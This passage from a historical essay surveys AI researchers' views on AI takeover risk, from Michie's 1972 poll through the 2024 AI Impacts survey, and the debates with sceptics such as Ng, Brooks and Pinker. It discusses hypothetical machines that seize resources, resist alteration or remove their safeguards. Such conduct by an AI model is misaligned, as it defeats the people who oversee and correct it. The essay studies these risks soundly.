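More independent support came from the legal scholar Richard Posner, who discussed the dangers of very capable AI in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). Muehlhauser's institute later judged that Posner had probably reached his views independently of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He agreed with them on the basic points but feared that machines would become self-aware, reconsider their goals and refuse to take orders from a less intelligent species. Bostrom's paperclip machine, by contrast, is dangerous because it never reconsiders its goal. Posner was therefore another qualified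 person who thought the danger worth examining, but his work does little to confirm the institutes' particular argument.

Whatever one thinks of these researchers' independence, some people were clearly responsible for the question. They earned salaries for working on it, and by 2012 other philosophers and AI researchers had published criticism of their arguments. They had also begun to train successors, since the Singularity Institute hosted students in AI-related subjects as visiting fellows to write papers and talks. But there were far fewer of them than even a cautious observer like Chalmers thought the subject deserved. He wrote in his 2012 reply that a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within the next century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it. The Singularity Institute spent enough on wages that year to employ about six people.

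## Opinion polls of AI researchers

Polls can reach AI researchers who never wrote about AI catastrophe. But before 2015 very few pollsters asked AI researchers about the dangers of AI, and most who did were themselves involved in the debate.

### Michie's poll of 1972

Michie's article in *Nature* reports a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. One question was about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial" and a few chose "overwhelming". Michie did not report how many people answered this question, but at most about 34 called the risk negligible.

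*Michie Survey*, a page by the research group AI Impacts, leaves open whether Michie ran the poll himself. He almost certainly did, because Powell found in the archives that the poll used the questionnaire Michie had given to the group at Lake Como.

Michie mentions only three answers to the question on takeover. If those were the only options, a respondent who thought the risk was small but worth some attention had no suitable choice. He also does not report a definition of takeover, so one respondent may have imagined a robot revolt and another a city run by computers that nobody understood.

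Most of the same computer scientists thought that success in machine intelligence would enhance people's intellectual and cultural life, so some probably expected great benefits and also saw a substantial risk of takeover. They disagreed widely about when machines would reach adult human intelligence. According to Muehlhauser (2016), 27 per cent expected it within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent later. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, give different percentages for the same question, but theirs add up to only 62. They may have mistaken numbers of people for percentages, in which case about sixty of the 67 answered the question.

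Michie wrote that there was no objective basis for forecasting the effects of machine intelligence, and that for the time being one could only record "samples of subjective opinion". But his poll is the best evidence of what ordinary AI researchers in the 1970s thought about takeover, and the researchers it sampled were divided over the danger.

### The gap after 1972

Nobody seems to have asked AI researchers the question again for more than thirty years. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues consulted AI experts the following year for *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973), but they asked when prototypes and commercial versions of potential AI products would appear, and whether the products' uses were possible and desirable.

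Muehlhauser looked for later polls about when machines would match people and knew of none from before 2005. He thinks few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973. A researcher who did not expect such machines for generations had little reason to ask colleagues whether the machines would be dangerous.

Many researchers still doubted in 2006 that such machines would ever exist. That year AI's surviving founders and many other prominent researchers met at Dartmouth College for the fiftieth anniversary of McCarthy's workshop. The organisers, including the computer ethicist James Moor, gave participants wireless voting devices and asked them 39 questions over three days. One was when machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 41 per cent said never and 41 per cent said in more than fifty years.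 The organisers did not publish the results, but Müller and Bostrom obtained them and printed the answers to three questions, all about dates.

The voters who chose "never" had a reason to reject versions of the danger that require a machine able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. But that is a very demanding standard. A machine might lack a sense of humour and still be better than people at planning and persuasion. Gradual takeover does not require a machine that matches people in every way either.

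The next poll on the dangers of AI took place in 2008, at a conference on global catastrophic risks. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* lists it among earlier anonymous surveys that asked about AI risk. The attendees were not a sample of AI researchers, however, so the poll is weak evidence of what researchers in the field thought.

Two small polls followed at conferences on human-level AI. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) surveyed attendees of a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. They got 21 replies, on paper and not anonymous, and the response rate is unknown. The typical respondent saw an even chance that a machine would pass a third-grade school exam by 2030 and do research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) anonymously polled attendees of an Oxford conference and got 35 replies, a response rate of 41 per cent. They asked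 by what year there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence if no global catastrophe halted progress. The median answer for a 50 per cent chance was 2050.

Müller and Bostrom describe both polls but repeat only the answers about dates. The 56 respondents' views on danger would not represent those of AI researchers in general anyway, because the respondents had chosen to attend meetings on a subject that most of their colleagues avoided.

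### Four groups of experts, 2012 to 2013

Müller and Bostrom tried to do better by polling four groups separately. The first was people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki. Most of them did no technical work, and many were critical of claims that AI would progress easily. The second group came from two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence and mostly did technical work. The third was the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers. For the fourth, Müller and Bostrom wrote to the hundred most cited living authors in AI they could find.

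"Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence: A Survey of Expert Opinion" avoided phrases such as "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" because people associated them with particular camps. It coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The survey asked respondents to assume that such a machine would exist at some point, and to divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects on humanity overall, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

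The last two columns of the table give the average probability for each of the two bad outcomes.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
| Artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 13% | 6% |
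| Most cited authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 13% | 18% |

In their summary, Müller and Bostrom put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. That figure depends on whom they asked, since more than two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller, Bostrom or both had organised or hosted. The Greek researchers and the most cited authors put the chance of the two bad outcomes together at about one in five, and the chance of existential catastrophe at well under one in ten.

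The most cited authors' answers are the best evidence of whether AI researchers had dismissed the danger, because these authors were senior, worked mainly on technical AI and probably did not know the pollsters. On average, they gave existential catastrophe an 8 per cent chance if high-level machine intelligence arrived. This is compatible with the AAAI panel's overall scepticism four years earlier, since people who give a danger an 8 per cent chance think it unlikely. But 8 per cent is very high for a danger that experts had supposedly examined and found unreal.

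The average comes from only 29 people, so a single answer of 100 per cent would have raised it by more than three points. The other 71 authors did not reply, and some may have thought the questions silly, especially as the invitation mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence. But even if all 71 had put the chance of catastrophe at zero, the average for the whole hundred would still have been above 2 per cent.

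More surprisingly, the philosophers gave existential catastrophe an 18 per cent chance, even though their group had invited Hubert Dreyfus, AI's best-known critic, to give a main lecture. Respondents had to assume that the machine existed, so they could expect trouble from it while doubting that AI would get that far, as some evidently did.

### Unprompted opinions

None of these polls produced a considered verdict, because respondents didn't have to examine an argument before answering. Müller and Bostrom asked few questions with simple choices so that more people would reply. Readers can't tell whether a respondent who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, or at zero, had worked through Omohundro's reasoning or was relying on impressions from a film.

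Powell instead objects that Michie's wish to turn opinions into numbers was typical of AI researchers, whose predictions had often been too optimistic. She sees a parallel in later writers, such as Müller and Bostrom, who use surveys to justify concentrating on extreme risks. She is right that a poll cannot make a danger real, and that researchers had no proven ability to forecast their own field. But her objection applies equally to anyone who cites AI researchers' opinions to show that the danger is imaginary.

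Some ways of polling come closer to a verdict. In the Delphi method, which Firschein and his colleagues used in 1973, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see how the others reasoned and may revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a recent study by two MIT groups, in which 272 experts from 37 countries judged 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. They thought that 18 of the 24 had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But the study counted losses of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, a far lower threshold than human extinction or permanent loss of control, so these estimates don't show how likely the experts thought those outcomes were.

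A poll can refute the claim that a profession has settled a question by finding widespread disagreement. It can't confirm the claim alone, because even widespread agreement would need separate evidence that it rested on reasons. About half of the people who answered Michie's question about takeover did not dismiss the risk, which is evidence that AI researchers had not settled that takeover was impossible.

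These people may have answered carelessly, and might have rejected the danger after more thought. But careless answers don't show that researchers had carefully considered the danger and ruled it out, so a critic who claims they had would need other evidence.

### Two polls from 2016

Two polls taken soon after the subject became respectable help check the earlier ones. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the larger one with three other researchers. They surveyed people who had published at leading machine learning conferences in 2015. This avoided the main weakness of the earlier polls, because publishing at these conferences doesn't depend on an interest in superintelligence. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) explains that each participant received a random selection of the questions, which let the pollsters cover many subjects without making the form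 too long.

These researchers gave 2061 as the year by which machines had an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. That is only 11 years later than the most cited authors' date, even though the standard was much harder. So the earlier dates probably did not come just from asking enthusiasts. The survey also drew far more attention than Michie's. Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the survey's paper was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017.

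Oren Etzioni, who had served on the AAAI panel, took the other poll because he distrusted Bostrom's use of surveys. He asked 193 AAAI Fellows, researchers honoured by the association for distinguished work, when people would achieve superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 of them replied, or 41 per cent. None expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent expected it in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent thought it would never happen. Etzioni published these figures in *MIT Technology Review* as evidence that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

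Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat to humanity. He had asked for a date, called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that people who chose a later date were not worried. That reasoning would count Russell as unworried, because he had taken part in the poll and answered "more than 25 years". It would also count Bostrom as unworried, because he thought that the respondents to his own survey had given too little weight to late dates.

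Dafoe and Russell compared the inference to ignoring climate change because its worst effects lie decades ahead. They also denied that the two surveys conflicted. More than half of Bostrom's respondents had given a date more than 25 years away for just an even chance of human-level machines, so one would expect most of Etzioni's to put superintelligence later still. And when Bostrom had asked the most cited authors about harm, more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 per cent chance to the two bad outcomes combined. ("On balance bad" covers much that is milder than catastrophe, so this does not mean that half of them feared extinction.)

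Etzioni replied that all three agreed claims about risk should be judged by data, and said his article had offered some. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow's insult to Bostrom and said that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not defend the inference that late dates meant a lack of danger, and wrote only that they differed on many details and that "time will tell".

Etzioni's sample was better than Bostrom's. The Fellows were well qualified, had no connection with conferences on superintelligence and replied at a higher rate than the most cited authors had in Bostrom's survey. But Etzioni wanted to show that experts did not consider superintelligence a threat, and asking when it would arrive could not show that. The quarter who said "never" presumably rejected the danger from superintelligence, if not from weaker systems. The two-thirds who said "more than 25 years"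 might have thought the danger unreal, or real but not urgent, or urgent because preparation would take decades, as Russell did. At most, the poll shows that many Fellows had grounds for deferring the question.

### Researchers' answers since 2022

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2022 it asked respondents to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, much as Müller and Bostrom had done. The median respondent gave 5 per cent to the worst outcome, for which the example was human extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2023 round, which covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. The survey worded the question about catastrophe in several ways. In one version, researchers estimated the chance that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or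 similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 who answered, the median was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, raised by a minority who gave very large figures.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. Before a Harvard event on the subject, the audience answered an adapted version of the same question, and the median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent. The wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced since 2023, but the audience had also chosen to attend, as had Müller and Bostrom's conference-goers.

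AI Impacts ran its newest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the pollsters wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 remained after the pollsters removed people they had invited by mistake. On the same question about extinction or disempowerment, the median answer had doubled to 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. When the pollsters combined three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

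Some of the other answers suggest that many researchers still had not thought the matter through. They gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close. The definitions and wording differed, but the pollsters could not fully explain the 56-year gap. The researchers were also divided about what to do. When asked what pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose a faster pace than the current one, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent no change. But 72 per cent wanted more research on AI safety.

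They also worried more about other risks than about takeover. Portfolio reports that 83 per cent thought AI helping to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words. These results are compatible, because a person can put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 per cent and still worry more about something that is already happening.

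The newest survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it drew on. It also predates the AI developments of 2025 and 2026. The news site Cybernews ran a smaller poll of 103 published researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, gives the answers to a question about AI systems that can improve themselves. About 30 per cent of respondents found it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33 per cent found it somewhat plausible, and 8 per cent found it not plausible at all.

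## Dismissive remarks by prominent researchers, and what they said later

People who say that AI researchers used to dismiss the danger usually have a few memorable remarks in mind, not a poll. Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google, made the most famous one while he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on "preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars".

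Remarks like this show that some prominent researchers were not worried. An outsider deciding whether to defer to them also needs to know what prompted them to speak and what reasons they gave.

### A cluster after *Superintelligence*

Most of the famous dismissals come from the months after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote his that November. On 14 November, the discussion website Edge published an attack on "the myth of AI" by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, with replies from the psychologist Steven Pinker and others. Etzioni's article was circulating by 10 December. Ng gave his interview in or shortly before February 2015, when Siegel (2015) linked to it in a Robohub post also called *The case against killer robots*. *Is AI a Myth?* (2014) described Lanier as one of several prominent thinkers who had challenged the excitement about AI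 within a few months.

Few of them were reviewing Bostrom's book. John Brockman, who ran Edge, writes in his introduction to Lanier (2014), *The Myth Of AI*, that Lanier was thinking about news reports on Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Brooks complained about articles in the press and about famous people "who are in tech but not AI". MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), a reply to the Edge discussion, says that some participants had probably not had time to read *Superintelligence*. A remark from that winter mostly shows how a researcher reacted to a newspaper story, so it is poor evidence of what he had concluded ten years earlier, or of whether he had considered the matter at all.

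Ng and Etzioni are partial exceptions because both served on the AAAI panel in 2008 and 2009, long before the headlines, and may have been repeating a view they formed then. Their opinions therefore deserve more weight than the others', although the panel never published a full argument.

In January 2015 Edge gathered a much larger set of opinions. According to MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, nearly 200 public intellectuals wrote essays on machines that think, in response to a prompt that quoted Bostrom and Hawking. Omohundro (2015) mentions in *Edge Essay* that contributors did not see one another's answers before submitting their own. The essays are not a collective judgement, because contributors did not have to answer one another's objections.

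Researchers and writers had dismissed related ideas before 2014, but mostly because they doubted the forecasts. In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the singularity. The subtitle of Nordmann (2008), *Singular Simplicity*, calls the story of the singularity "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong". IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum* argued that the brain was far too complex for anyone to copy consciousness in a computer soon. The magazine also asked a group that included Pinker, Hofstadter and Gordon Moore of Intel whether a singularity or machine consciousness would ever happen. An announcement of the issue in Nanowerk News (2008) criticised the debate as "too rarely a real argument" and too focused on avoiding death. The singularity these writers doubted was largely Ray Kurzweil's, in which people merge with machines and live for ever.

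Someone who thinks a machine won't arrive soon may still expect it to be dangerous. Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* (2008) summarises an interview from the same month in which Hofstadter said that if Kurzweil's ideas came to pass, it "certainly would spell the end of human life", and that he preferred a world where computers were still very stupid. In *The Singularity Is Far*, another response to Kurzweil, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepted that people might build superintelligent AI within a century. But he thought it less likely than his readers supposed, and no reason to neglect war, poverty or disease.

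Some critics were still responding to Kurzweil's arguments in 2014. The physicist Lee Smolin complained on Edge that people who worried about AI seemed to offer only a prediction based on Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a computer chip. MIRI replied that neither it nor Bostrom's institute made that argument.

### Intelligence without ambition

Several of the sceptics held that an intelligent machine would have no reason to turn on people. Etzioni wrote that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy" (quoted in Naam, 2015, *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*). Samuel had said much the same to Wiener in 1960.

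Pinker argued the point best. He thought frightening stories about AI "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and said that being smart is not the same as wanting something. He argued that despots' urges came from natural selection in one species of primate, and that other intelligent systems need not share them.

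MIRI accepted nearly all of Pinker's argument but denied that it was reassuring. It replied that he had in effect stated Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that intelligence and goals are independent. MIRI argued that a very capable machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would have the same reasons as Bostrom's paperclip maker to seize resources and remove people who might interfere, even if it had no desire to dominate anyone.

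The reply works against Pinker because the argument for takeover does not depend on the motive he attacked. But the reply does depend on someone giving the machine a goal with no natural stopping point, and on the machine being capable enough to defeat everyone who objects. Pinker discussed neither assumption, and disputing either would have made his case stronger.

Etzioni was in a weaker position than Pinker because his own work contains a counterexample. A contributor to *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us*, an online discussion of his article, pointed out that he had co-written a well-known paper on long-term AI safety in 1994. In that paper, written with Weld, the program that deletes irreplaceable files has no will of its own and does harm by following instructions.

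Ramez Naam, a technologist who had managed AI researchers, added that companies have good commercial reasons not to build sentient machines, because nobody would want a self-driving car that had opinions, asked for a raise or refused to enter certain neighbourhoods. He is probably right about the car, but customers would pay for a machine that pursues their goals very effectively, and Bostrom's paperclip maker is such a machine, whether or not it is sentient.

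The technology writer Kevin Kelly raised a more technical doubt on Edge. The usual frightening story, as he understood it, was that a machine would make itself impossible to alter, and he could not see what it would gain by doing so. Omohundro had answered this in 2008 by arguing that a machine whose goals change will stop pursuing its present ones. Kelly also wrote that, as far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted. MIRI mentioned the trading programs that nearly bankrupted Knight Capital before anyone could react. Wiener had warned in 1960 of this kind of failure, in which criticism comes too late, though one firm's near-bankruptcy is far from an existential risk.

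### Centuries away

Brooks made the most detailed case that the danger was too remote to worry about. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he called it a mistake to worry about anyone developing malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He was running a robotics firm at the time, and his former company made the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner.

He began with deep learning, which had enabled machines to tell whether a picture shows a cat. He argued that such a machine does not know what a cat is, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. It has no goals, and it cannot work out what would follow if one of its beliefs were false. Researchers had tried for decades to supply such knowledge. Doug Lenat's team had spent twenty years writing down facts about the world as millions of logical sentences, but no AI system had gained even a simple understanding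 of the world from them.

Brooks did not expect faster computers to close the gap. He pointed out that aeroplanes had been flying for over a century before researchers at MIT got one to land on a branch, as birds do, by working out the mathematics of stalling. He said he might start to believe in simulated human brains once somebody had simulated a worm's. He thought that in thirty years, with spectacular luck, people would have AI with the intentions of a lizard.

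His example of the Roomba is less comforting than he intended. The robot finds its way around furniture and circles a dirty patch until it is clean, but it treats a person like any other obstacle. This is harmless because a Roomba is small and weak. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were worried about a very powerful machine that was equally indifferent to people.

Brooks also wrote that a successful malevolent machine would need an understanding of the world, better hands or tools than people have, and enough insight into people to outwit them. A machine that took over without malice would need most of these too, so his article is a serious argument that sudden takeover was not close in 2014.

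The review of predictions that Brooks cited does not support his estimate of centuries. In it, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions about human-level AI, dating back to 1950. Experts' predictions did not differ from other people's, and many in both groups put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". If he was right, his own guess deserves no special trust. In the same article, he called the time scale "a completely open question" and told readers to relax for a few hundred years.

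Ng was less sure than his joke suggests. He saw no path by which the software that engineers were writing could turn evil, and he thought human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". His interviewer asked about the next forty years and noted that Ng did not answer. Ng said that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that this was too far away for him to know how to work on it productively.

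He was deferring the question, arguing that the danger was distant and that nobody could yet do anything useful about it. The second claim was already doubtful. Weld and Etzioni had built a planner in 1994 that avoided specified harms, and Soares and his colleagues were finding out why a shutdown button is hard to design. These results were small, but other researchers could build on them.

Ng's comparison with Mars also depends on trouble coming slowly. Settlers would see their numbers rise for decades before the planet became crowded, and could respond. People might have no such warning of an intelligence explosion. The joke works only if there won't be one, but Ng didn't argue for that.

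Defenders of early work often mention the physicist Ernest Rutherford. Dafoe and Russell write that he dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than a day later. This shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible in his own subject. But it is one case, and people remember it because Rutherford was wrong. Szilard demonstrated a fission reaction in March 1939, more than five years after his idea, so even here there was some time between the idea and the danger.

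The two sides were closer on dates than the quarrel suggests. In MIRI's reply, the author wrote that he and Bostrom put more weight on late dates than the most cited AI researchers did. He wanted work to begin because he expected the problem to take "several decades of careful preparation", which would mean starting decades before the machines arrived. To defend waiting, Ng and Brooks needed to show that the problem was easier than that or that the machines were centuries away, and neither did.

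### A distraction from present harms

Lanier thought that talk of superintelligent machines did damage whether or not anyone ever built one. Online translation, for example, depends on phrases taken from millions of human translators. The programs need new examples every day because language changes, yet nobody pays the translators for them. When companies present the result as the work of an intelligent machine, people overlook the translators. Lanier compared this to priests telling labourers that they are building pyramids for a god. He had a similar complaint about programs that recommend books or partners, because nobody can tell how much they measure people's tastes and how much they manipulate them.

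Lanier then offered a thought experiment about AI takeover, in which someone works out how to print cheap drones that can kill. In one case teenagers or terrorists release swarms of them, and in another an AI system does. Lanier saw no important difference between the two. He argued that the harm comes from the drones, which he called the actuators, so society should find ways to control those. He thought that worrying about the algorithm lets people avoid a difficult political problem.

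This is good advice about drones, but it treats whoever controls them as interchangeable, which they are only if they are about equally capable. Police can trace teenagers, arrest them or wait for them to get bored. A machine much cleverer than the police could anticipate all this, and could respond to a ban on one kind of drone by looking for another weapon or persuading someone to build one. MIRI compared Lanier's view to saying that people rule the planet because of their actuators rather than their intelligence. Lanier also wrote that no algorithm was good enough to run such an attack "for the time being", which again is a reason to defer the question.

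In a passage that Naam quotes, Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, said that developers should take seriously the risk that trading algorithms might crash the economy, or that power grids might overreact to fluctuations and cut off electricity. He called predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" unrealistic. His worries resemble those of Michie's group, which feared in 1972 that cities would come to depend on connected systems that nobody could control. The risks he took seriously could be early stages of a gradual takeover, rather than the sudden one he dismissed.

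Others complained that fear of AI was drowning out discussion of its benefits. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, asked an audience of AI researchers in 2016 to imagine that all discussion of DNA after its discovery had been about how people could abuse it. Dafoe and Russell answered this kind of complaint by saying that nobody tells nuclear engineers who study meltdowns that they are failing to consider the benefits of cheap electricity. Vardi had a fair point about newspaper coverage, but it was not a reason to leave the danger unstudied.

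### Time to build safeguards

Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, was perhaps the most outspoken sceptic. He called questions about the singularity "so far out that we can write science fiction about it". Asked what would stop a benevolent superintelligent machine from removing its own safeguards, he remarked that most people who raised this were not AI researchers or even computer scientists, which does not answer the question.

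When someone asked LeCun to clarify, he was far more moderate. *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes him as saying that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it" and design precautions. He recommended panels on AI ethics, like those that bioethicists set up before genetic engineering was widely used. He added that "we have quite a bit of time" and credited the point to Yoshua Bengio, another leader of deep learning.

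Horvitz, who had commissioned the AAAI panel, had similarly mixed views. He told American public radio that expecting a virtual receptionist to take over the world was like expecting a kite to turn into a 747. But he had "mixed feelings" about the singularity, and thought the stakes were high enough to justify spending time and effort on it even if the chance was small. He and other researchers had been asking how to design an emergency off switch for a computer that can redesign itself. Newspapers called him a voice of reassurance, and the kite remark does sound reassuring when it is quoted alone.

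These researchers assumed that someone would have time to work out the safeguards. Thomas Dietterich, the president of AAAI, gave one reason to expect this when he said in 2016 that he doubted there would be an intelligence explosion of the kind Bostrom described. Without one, engineers could study each generation of machines before building the next.

David McAllester, who thought a singularity inevitable and "incredibly dangerous", argued for the same strategy in more detail. He thought early general AI would be safe because it would not be very intelligent, and that researchers could use it to test ways of making AI friendly before a more dangerous era began. This is the best version of the claim that engineers will handle the problem. It works only if weak machines go wrong in the same ways as strong ones, which the critics of machine ethics had already questioned in 2009. It also requires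 somebody to do the tests, so it supports hiring researchers early, whereas people usually say that engineers will cope as a reason not to bother.

### Two lists of names

In May 2015 Naam asked what "actual AI researchers" thought about AI risk, and quoted Etzioni, Littman, LeCun and Ng, followed by himself. Alexander's reply named ten living researchers, along with Turing and Good. Littman's department at Brown soon announced that Naam had quoted him (Polhemus 2015, *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI*), and the Future of Life Institute relayed Alexander's list (Krakovna 2015, *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*).

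Naam gave no rule for choosing his four. Alexander accused him of repeating the same cherry-picked names as other journalists. Alexander's own stated rule was to include only full professors with highly cited papers, or well-respected scientists in industry, who had made several strong statements about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI". This rule excluded any professor who had studied the arguments and rejected them, however distinguished. Alexander also thanked people at MIRI and the Future of Life Institute for their help.

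The "and/or" matters too, because some of the ten expected superintelligence without fearing it. Moravec looked forward to machines becoming humanity's heirs. Marcus Hutter, of the Australian National University, expected computing to speed up enormously but was less sure that intelligence would explode. The consequences he predicted included a sudden fall in the value of an individual life. Murray Shanahan, of Imperial College London, saw both a threat to humanity's existence and an opportunity. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, expected the risks to become practically important once machines passed human level, which he predicted would happen in the mid-2020s.

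Jürgen Schmidhuber, who built some of the most advanced neural networks of the time, called Russell's concerns reasonable when asked directly. He suggested a machine that would rewrite its own code only when it could prove that the change served its original goals, so that people could set it on the right path at the start. He immediately noted that others might build such machines with different goals, and that the machines would compete.

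Grace (2017) explains in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* that a good collection of quotations shows that worry is no longer a fringe view, but readers cannot infer how common each view is without knowing how many researchers there are and what determines whose opinions are published. Lists of four and ten names are both tiny samples of a profession with thousands of members. The lists do show that by 2015 well-qualified people publicly held opposing views, so an outsider who cited "the experts" on either side was choosing among them.

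Researchers' public statements may also have differed from their private views. Russell wrote that senior people who had never shown any public concern were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously". This is weak evidence, because he named nobody and was himself campaigning for the issue to be taken seriously. But it fits with Davison's nervousness about discussing superhuman AI in "the proper scientific circles".

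### Sceptics who did not move

Ng's position had hardly changed just over a year later, when he made the Mars comparison again at a conference in San Francisco on 9 March 2016. According to Higginbotham's *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016), he conceded that robots might some day be intelligent enough to worry about, but said he was more concerned about jobs.

Etzioni did not change his view either when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol that spring. He told GeekWire that AlphaGo was "nothing more than a fancy calculator" and "doesn't even know it won". He was right that the program could do little except play Go. But it beat Lee without knowing it had won, so a machine's lack of understanding is not a reason to think people can defeat it. Etzioni also had a professional interest in reassuring people about AI, because he ran the Allen Institute for Artificial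 Intelligence. According to Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, Paul Allen had founded the institute partly to promote AI's benefits and counter more alarming messages.

### Why most researchers stayed out of it

Ng, Etzioni and LeCun were unusual in commenting publicly at all. Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, found that few AI specialists had taken part in the public debates that shaped opinion and policy. Well-known people with no technical training in AI dominated those debates. The 25 specialists Galanos interviewed in Britain between 2017 and 2019 feared that hype would harm their research by leading the public to expect or dread more than they could deliver. Many admitted that they exaggerated a little themselves to win funding.

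*Artificial intelligence: where's the philosophical scrutiny?* (2016), a *Prospect* article by an AI professor, described the same reluctance while it was happening. It reports on Bostrom's talk to the AAAI conference in Phoenix that February. Some researchers complained on social media that the invitation gave him credibility he didn't deserve. Etzioni got a supportive laugh when he pointed out that the talk contained no data, though he acknowledged that the nature of the problem made this unavoidable. The professor wrote that most of those in the field "shrugged and continued with their research as usual".

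Like Krueger, the professor traced this to the disappointments that followed earlier hype. Some researchers stopped calling their work AI, and others worked on narrow problems such as scheduling observations for the Hubble Space Telescope. Researchers won their colleagues' respect by improving an algorithm, and few conference papers dealt with philosophical questions. A typical course, including the professor's own, spent a little time on philosophy and then moved to technical material.

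Researchers also had a better reason to be calm. They thought essential parts of a general intelligence were still missing, because programs that beat people at chess relied on special techniques that were of little use elsewhere. But the professor acknowledged that most AI researchers had also dismissed deep learning before a few stubborn people made it work, so their forecasts could be wrong even over a few years.

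This account is valuable because it dates from 2016 and the professor was not an alarmist. The article expresses doubt that anyone could predict AI's progress to the end of the century, and says researchers did not yet know how to approach superintelligence. It describes a profession that avoided the question for understandable reasons, and mentions no earlier study that had settled it.

### Krueger's account of the years after 2012

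Krueger has given the fullest account of attitudes inside a leading deep learning laboratory. He took an online course by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, in late 2012, and joined Bengio's group at the University of Montreal the next year. He expected that the experts would either have good reasons not to worry, look forward to machines replacing humanity, or not have really thought about it. He found that most hadn't really thought about it, although a few did welcome replacement.

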